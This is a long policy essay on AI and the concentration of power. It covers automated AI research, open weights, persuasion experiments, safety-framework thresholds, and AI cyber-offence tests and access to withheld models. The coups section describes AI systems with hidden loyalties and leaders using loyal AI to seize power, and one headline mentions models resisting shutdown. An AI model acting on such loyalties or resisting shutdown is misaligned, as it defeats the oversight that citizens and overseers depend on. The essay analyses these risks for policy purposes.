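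In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

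OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. Agents' estimated success rate without help had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

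OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, the agents raise output per person by about two thirds, much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. People may be bad at answering either question, but researchers have some reason to think before naming a large number when it means giving up colleagues.

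Anthropic's framework requires stronger precautions once AI has helped to double the speed of progress. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged the danger from automated research to be low in its February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

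Anthropic's August risk report again found no sustained doubling, and this time Anthropic let METR check the claim. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation, which had access to internal test scores, training data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR ruled out extra computing power in training as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its old speed.

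METR's estimate is just short of a doubling, and the uncertainty is far larger than the shortfall. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle whether there has been a doubling, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive. The stated reason was that the evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques. If so, Anthropic can't prove how fast it is moving without giving away some of its advantage. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and that it came out shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. A fast research loop might impress investors, but a confirmed doubling would also bring Anthropic extra obligations.

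Models did less well in an outside test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the original technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test used only one technique, so it can't show how models would do across the field. But it measures whether an agent can carry a project from an idea to a useful result, which the companies' figures mostly leave out. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR likewise concluded that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself, but found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next year.

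AI already makes research at a leading company much faster, though probably by less than its staff think, and humans still choose the direction. This speed matters more for the balance of power than AI's autonomy does, because a company whose researchers work twice as fast can outpace its rivals long before AI can replace those researchers.

### Copies, speed and quality

Research is only one use for artificial labour. The same agents can write software, review contracts or answer letters from the public, and a useful measure of the total is the effective workforce:

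effective workforce = copies × speed × quality

Copies are the agents running at one time, speed is how much work each does in an hour, and quality is how good that work is. Computing power limits copies and speed together, because the same chips can run many slow agents or fewer fast ones.

Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this formula in which effective researchers equal computing power multiplied by a quality term. Their figures, which rest on research from 2023, imply that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to 16% to 35% more computing power. The gap between gpt-oss and GPT-5 in August 2025 was about nine points, so GPT-5's advantage was equivalent to having roughly 4 to 15 times as much computing power. The formula assumes that enough mediocre agents can always replace a good one, which is plausible for sorting invoices but doubtful for inventing a new training method.

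Anthropic, one example of a holder with large data centres, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any given time in August, Raj reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* prices such work at about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours of research, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, running 30,000 agents around the clock would cost $675,000 an hour, or almost $6 billion a year.

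A small firm that downloads Kimi K3 can't use it without enough chips to run it. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even when each is compressed to half a byte. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the firm needs 18 of them just to load the weights. If the firm instead rents computing power at $22.50 an hour per agent, $1,000 a day keeps about two agents running around the clock.

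Cheaper open models improve the firm's position. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, a run on DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one seventieth as much as a run on Anthropic's Opus models. If the same ratio held for office work and research, the firm could run about 130 agents, and Anthropic would have 230 times as many. If DeepSeek's model were also nine index points behind, the difference in quality would multiply Anthropic's advantage by another 4 to 15, to between 900 and 3,400 times. Publishing better weights could remove at most that factor of 4 to 15, because the factor of 230 comes from money and chips.

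This weakens the counterweight argument less than it seems to, because a decisive advantage requires a lead over all rivals acting together. On the same assumptions, 230 small firms each spending $1,000 a day could run as many agents as Anthropic, and only a few thousand could match its effective workforce. They would do best at work that divides easily, such as looking after their own customers or securing their own networks. They would do much worse at frontier research, where a single experiment needs thousands of chips. Published weights are therefore a better counterweight to a company that sells labour than to one that uses it to improve its own models.

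The count of 30,000 also exaggerates what Anthropic gets from its agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If that were true of all 30,000, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment. The need for human attention currently limits the owners of large data centres more than it limits a firm with two agents and an attentive manager. This check on the large owners' advantage will weaken as agents need less supervision. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, with humans still choosing the direction.

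Owning chips also protects the owner against losing any particular model. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power that researchers allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but they moved about 85% of the lost amount to other models. Someone with weights but no chips has no comparable fallback.

### When rulers and employers need fewer people

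A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and either group can refuse. Employers face a milder check, because staff can strike, resign or talk to journalists. If AI can do the work, a refusal hinders the person in charge much less.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a sudden seizure of power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then deploy. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan a takeover or develop new weapons. The paper's recommendations include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

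Publishing model weights helps most against plots that depend on sole access to a powerful model. If a parliament, a court and rival agencies can all run a model nearly as good as the plotters' model, the plotters have less of an advantage. Publishing weights does little to stop a ruler from building an army whose AI systems are loyal to him, since he can train those systems however he likes and may even start from a published model.

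Critics can reasonably reply that armies adopt new technology slowly and in public view, and that a coup still requires people to occupy government buildings. AI might also make coups harder. A state could train its military systems to refuse illegal orders, and bribes or threats against family, which can sway soldiers, would not work on them. Whether this succeeds depends on who controls the training and whether anyone else can inspect it. Slow military procurement gives countries time to set rules for that control and inspection, but does not ensure that they will.

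Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes a risk that arises from ordinary incentives and doesn't require a conspiracy. Some states with large oil revenues neglect schools and civil rights because their income doesn't depend on a productive population. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government and large company in that position. Once AI produces most of the income, the people in power gain little by investing in anyone else. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace the most junior workers first, then more senior ones.

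Anthropic's staffing fits the start of that pattern. The junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But total technical hiring grew, and the company tripled in size in a year, so the evidence so far shows that Anthropic has changed whom it wants to hire, not that it needs fewer people.

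Oil is also an imperfect comparison. Norway found oil after it had built strong democratic institutions, and it stayed a democracy with generous public services. Most rich democracies would also have their institutions in place before advanced AI arrives. Unlike oil exporters, companies mostly sell to the public at home, so they would lose customers if the public had no income. I doubt this would hold forever, because firms can sell to governments and to each other, but it would slow the process. The Norwegian case is the better objection, and it implies that the outcome depends on what governments do while they still need their citizens' work.

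Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that humans could lose power without anyone intending it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Competition pushes firms and states to replace people with cheaper AI, and each replacement slightly reduces that need. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes have less reason to resist.

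Pensioners are a good counterexample because they do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and get a great deal from governments. People without jobs might keep their influence in the same way, and AI advisers could help them notice and defend their interests. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would be angry if the state stopped paying. If hardly anyone worked, no large group of workers would have that motive. Voting rights would survive only as long as the people who control the police and army chose to respect them, which brings back the problem of loyal AI systems.

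Publishing weights does not prevent this kind of loss and could speed it up, because cheap models let every firm and ministry replace people sooner. Thousands of owners with equally good AI could limit one another's power while most other people lost influence over all of them.

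## Persuasion as a source of power and a disputed threshold

A ruler who can replace soldiers and officials with AI may still have to win elections, which requires persuading voters. AI could help with that too, but "persuasion" covers several different things.

Using a model to deceive one person is misuse. For example, a fraudster might have a model pose as a bank and trick a customer into handing over her savings. This harms the customer and is usually a crime, and AI makes the problem worse because the fraudster can hold thousands of such conversations without hiring staff. He gets richer, but he gains no power over a country unless he deceives someone like a minister or a general.

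Shifting opinion at scale is harder to classify. Political parties, charities and lobbyists do it lawfully all the time, so it is misuse only when they lie or hide who is speaking. It becomes a form of power when one side can do it much better or much more often than its rivals.

Controlling a channel that others use to reach the public is a form of power, even when nobody misuses it. For example, the company behind a popular chatbot decides what the chatbot will argue for, and the company behind a messaging service decides who can send messages.

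### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Researchers have mostly studied how well AI shifts opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader moved opinion than that chat did.

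| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers picked at random | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Own choice of issues, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, retested | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
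| AI models | An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Debaters made more factual claims after using it, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI was on average.

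AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

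The fourth experiment tested behaviour by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21. However, donating part of a £1 bonus one has just received is a small decision compared with changing one's vote.

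The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a new donation round after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence. Repeated conversations might have more, but the study didn't test this.

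The setting also makes AI look more persuasive, because the participants were paid to sit through a political conversation with a stranger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) makes a comparison closer to ordinary campaigning. It found in two survey experiments that seven recent models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. But an advertisement also reaches people who would never agree to discuss policy with a chatbot.

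### Whether small models can keep up

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends less on its size than on what developers do to it after its initial training. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. If persuasiveness came mainly from size, the companies with the most computing power would have the most persuasive models, and published models would trail them.

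To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same conversational training to open models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the original model added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Across all the models, including those tuned by companies, the figure was 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2.

Later training had effects of the same order at far lower cost. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe both were the same size. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda.

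The most important result for open weights is that Llama-3.1-8B, a published model small enough to run on a laptop, became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked the most promising. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9.

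So small published models can match some large closed ones at persuasion, and the later experiment gives a reason to expect this to continue. If speed and volume explain most of AI's advantage over people, small models share that advantage. The ability to persuade therefore looks easier to spread than the ability to do AI research, which requires thousands of chips even with a good model.

However, the Llama result relied on a second model to pick the replies. That model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. A party that downloaded only Llama would have neither the second model nor the conversations. It could train a replacement on one of today's stronger open models, but it would still need thousands of conversations with a record of how far each had changed someone's mind. AISI's policy is not to share its transcripts,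 partly because outsiders could use them to train persuasive models. A company whose chatbot has millions of weekly users is much better placed to collect this kind of data. The comparison also dates from May 2025 at the latest, so it does not show how a small model would compare with the best closed models of late 2026.

### Reach and control of the channel

A model's skill at persuasion matters only if people talk to it. Suppose one party's model moves opinion by 13 points per conversation and reaches one voter in a hundred, while its rival's model moves opinion by 9 points but reaches one in ten. Averaged over all voters, the first party's model moves opinion by 0.13 points and the rival's by 0.9, about seven times as much, even though the rival's model is less persuasive per conversation.

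Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns, companies and states could use the best models more than anyone else, or the developers could gain leverage over everyone by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The developers' leverage would remain even if every campaign had equal access. Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely, by helping small charities and activists compete with rivals who can afford professionals.

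Published weights are a fairly good remedy when a developer refuses to argue one side's case, because a campaign that OpenAI turns away can run an open model instead. They help much less with reach, because the campaign still has to get its messages onto somebody's platform, and voters who ask a company's chatbot about politics will still hear from that company's model. Testing a model also largely misses the power that comes from controlling the channel, since the same weights give far more power to a company with an audience than to a hobbyist without one.

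### How persuasion left one list and joined two others

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded persuasion from low to critical, alongside three other categories of risk. The April 2025 version removed persuasion. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the remaining measures as rules for the models' behaviour, restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

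Some critics objected to the removal (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. It probably fails on severity, since a manipulated election may cause no deaths, injuries or economic damage. The harm may also be possible to remedy, because voters can usually reverse a bad result at the next election, as long as the winner still allows elections. Measurability is unlikely to be the problem, because persuasion is easier to test in randomised experiments on real people than most dangerous abilities are.

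In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also developed new tests for this ability. In the current text, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

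The company recommends the same security level for such a model's weights as for those of models that reach its biological and cyber thresholds. It argues against anything more costly because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society can defend itself. Both reasons are plausible for a wave of fake accounts, which journalists and platforms can expose, but they are weaker if the manipulator can silence the journalists.

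Google DeepMind (2026) has since described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measure both attitudes and behaviour. They assess efficacy (whether the model changes minds) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). The experiments with debaters suggest that efficacy is the more useful measure, because a model can change many minds with rapid factual claims while using few recognisably manipulative tactics.

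CSET notes that developers covered by the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the wider risks they must consider include harm to democratic processes. But the code does not set a level at which a model becomes too persuasive. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer defines its own risk tiers and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, so two developers can set different thresholds.

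Small models are likely to fall outside the code. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23, roughly a thirteenth of that, yet with the right help it was as persuasive as GPT-4o. A limit on training computation is a poor way to find persuasive models if persuasiveness depends largely on what someone does to a model after training.

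### A government campaigns for itself

Suppose a governing party seeking re-election downloads a published model and uses it to text every undecided voter, openly in its own name, with true statements about the party's record. The campaign breaks no law, and the opposition could download the same model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have no threshold for persuasion, so the campaign would not cross any of their thresholds. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning might keep the party from using ChatGPT, but they have no effect on another developer's model running on the party's own servers. California's law covers deaths, injuries and property damage, and the campaign causes none of these.

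An election could well count as one of Google DeepMind's high-stakes contexts, and the model might change enough minds. But the threshold also requires severe harm, and Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by "threat actors". It is hard to call an elected government a threat actor for telling voters the truth about its record, or to call its re-election a harm. Google DeepMind's tests might still flag one of its own models as too persuasive, because somebody else could misuse it. The company would then restrict that model, but the restriction would not affect the model the party had already downloaded.

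The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* includes reasonably foreseeable "negative effects on democratic processes" among systemic risks. These effects can occur without casualties or a crime. An assessor could argue that an election is unfair if one side can hold a long conversation with every voter and the other can't afford to, even if every message is true. But the developer must make its main assessment before the model goes on the market, when it doesn't know which party will use the model or with what budget.

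No current threshold would clearly cover this case. The model alone gives the party little advantage, since everyone can have it. The advantage comes from what the government already holds, such as a public budget, official apps, citizens' contact details and, in some countries, the right to choose the election date. The effect of a conversation fades within months, so a government that can call an election at short notice can talk to voters just before they vote.

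OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs societal solutions is therefore stronger for this case than for fraud or covert propaganda. Spending limits and bans on using state resources for party campaigns apply whichever model a party uses, and they can take into account the gap between what each side can do. They work only where courts and election authorities can enforce them against the government in office.

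## Cyber offence as both a misuse category and a source of state power

Cyber offence, the ability to break into other people's computer systems, is both a means of crime and a source of state power. It seems easier to list as a misuse than persuasion, because most persuasion is lawful, while a criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers clearly does severe harm. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have thresholds for it. Governments run large agencies to develop the same ability, which they use to spy on rivals and sabotage their equipment. The threat of further attacks can also make a rival back down.

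Little separates the misuse of cyber tools from their use for state power. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited it. In April 2017, a group that had obtained the tool published it. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of England's public health trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which would make the attack a state operation too.

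A test of whether a model can break into well-defended networks measures both danger and power, because that ability helps criminal gangs and states alike, whereas instructions for a nerve agent do not. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department.

### Why states want flaws that nobody else knows

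When a software company learns of a flaw in its product, it writes a patch to fix it, and users install the patch. If a state finds a flaw the company doesn't know about, there is no patch, and the state may be able to get into many of the systems that run the software.

The value of the flaw depends on how long it stays secret. If there is a 2% chance each month that someone else finds it, the state has a 78% chance of still being the only one to know after a year, and the secret lasts about four years on average. If the monthly chance is 20%, those figures fall to 7% and five months.

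The consequences of hoarding a flaw also depend on who else finds it. A defender will report it, and it loses its value as users install the patch. A rival state may keep it secret, in which case both states can use it and the first state's own ministries and power stations are open to attack. An agency that hoards flaws in widely used software is betting that its rivals are worse at finding them.

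That bet gets worse when many people have models that are good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Any agency that had been relying on it lost a secret that human searchers had not exposed in all that time.

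However, a state with a model that finds new flaws within hours doesn't need a large reserve of old ones, so each secret flaw is worth less to it. The model itself is worth more, provided that rivals have nothing as good. Exclusive access to the best model could therefore matter more than exclusive knowledge of any flaw. A developer creates this exclusive access when it withholds a model from the public and gives it to a chosen few.

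### What the tests have measured

AISI compared open and closed models on a 32-step simulated intrusion called The Last Ones. It also uses two other simulated networks, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest of the three, has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Models have to take over each network without human help.

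| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
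| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

No model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack test, before April. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

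AISI also estimates how fast models are improving by measuring their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a success rate of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's short cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. At the revised rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly tripling.

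Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so despite AISI's limit on how much text a model can process per task, which keeps results comparable over years but understates what recent models can do.

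AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

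Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the result. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had switched off one Windows protection, the software lacked recent patches, and no human or AI team was watching the network. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so an OpenAI customer could not simply repeat the attack. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that much of the success came from the newer models' greater capability. AISI regards the results as a lower bound.

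The lack of defenders in these tests matters more for spying than for crime. A gang that locks a hospital's files needs to stay hidden only until it has finished, and then it wants the hospital to notice. A spy may want to read a ministry's email undetected for years. None of the tests shows whether a model can stay hidden that long, so they are better evidence of what AI could do for a gang or a saboteur than for an intelligence service.

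Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months.

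### Who received the withheld abilities

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 12 launch partners, all based in the United States, included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

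In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

Some of the recipients were not on the public list. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises an Axios report whose sources said the NSA was one of these. One source added that other parts of the Defense Department were using the model more widely. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays from the same report that Britain's intelligence services had access through AISI. If Axios is right, the arrangement for checking a model's dangers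 also gave intelligence services access to it.

Organisations with access mostly used Mythos Preview to search their own systems for flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly on site to adapt the model, but the report did not establish whether they took part in active operations.

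At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the dispute did not cover hacking foreign governments. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what attackers could do with it. The NSA is also an attacker when it breaks into a foreign network, and whether that counts as misuse depends on whose network it is.

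OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber in September. It then limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and gave ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A company can divide access in this way only if it keeps the weights to itself. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and released it in mid-November.

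### What the restriction does to the balance between states

A misuse rule can help a company decide whether to offer a cyber capability to everyone, but it doesn't help much in deciding which governments should have it. The developer's own government is likely to get it first. The United States and Britain had Mythos Preview in April. China and Iran presumably did not, unless they stole it, and had to wait for a published model of the same kind.

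That wait gave the Americans and British an advantage for about five months, until GLM-5.3 came out. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a holder with a lead of four to six months can complete cyber tasks about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as those its rivals can complete. Some effects of the lead also outlast it, since a state that breaks into a rival's network in May may still have access in October, after the rival has downloaded an equally good model.

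Project Glasswing partly works against the same agencies. When Microsoft patches a flaw in Windows, the patch protects ministries in Beijing as well as in London, and an American agency that had been using the flaw no longer can. But Glasswing partners have little reason to look for and report flaws in software that only Chinese or Iranian organisations use, while the NSA has a strong reason to find them and keep them secret. So withholding the model and repairing shared software makes everyone who uses that software safer, but probably leaves America's rivals relatively more exposed.

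US allies have little control over their access to American models. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a public version with extra safeguards). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. The worry was therefore about misuse, but the order restricted users by nationality, so it applied to hospitals in allied countries as well as to hostile hackers.

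According to TechSpot, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that even parts of the NSA had lost access to the model. By the time Hugging Face was investigating the July attack on its servers, it was again able to try Fable.

Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have removed the American and British lead at once, making the balance between states more even. It would also have given the model to every criminal gang on the same day, and hospitals would have been among those harmed. The counterweight argument is weaker here than in commerce. Two companies with equally good models limit what each other can charge, but two states with equally good means of attack can still switch off each other's power stations.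 Fear of retaliation may restrain them, but it works poorly on a state such as North Korea, which has few computers for others to attack, and on gangs that nobody can find.

The country with the strongest cyber capabilities may also have the most to lose from cyberattacks. Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the NSA had told him about an authorised test in which Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot notes that no government agency has confirmed this, and it is unclear how much access the model had at the start. If the account is even roughly right, the US government had good reason to keep the model from others to protect its own systems, apart from any concern about hospitals.

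Equal access would make states safer only if defenders can use the models to repair their systems before attackers use them to get in.

### Whether withholding weakens defenders

Many companies think that restrictions hurt defenders rather than attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on a closed model broke into Hugging Face, which then tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

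The July letter from more than 70 companies makes this argument more generally. It says that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate their attacks. It adds that open models let more people find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

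The best reply to the letter is that an attacker can use a flaw on the day he finds it, while a defender has to check that it is real, tell the maker, wait for a patch and get every user to install it. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching them has become the bottleneck. If attackers had received the model on the same day as defenders, they would have had thousands of unpatched flaws to choose from.

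WannaCry shows how long the last step can take. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but the affected hospitals had not protected their computers in time. Haigh now advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours and to replace or disconnect old ones they can't patch. Few hospitals can do either quickly, because many scanners and laboratory machines depend on old software.

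A delay in publication is therefore useful only to organisations that learn about the flaws during it. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, at most about one for every thousand expected to need the tools. The others benefit when a member repairs software they use, but they can't search their own systems with the same model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but one of those companies made GLM-5.3 public within about three.

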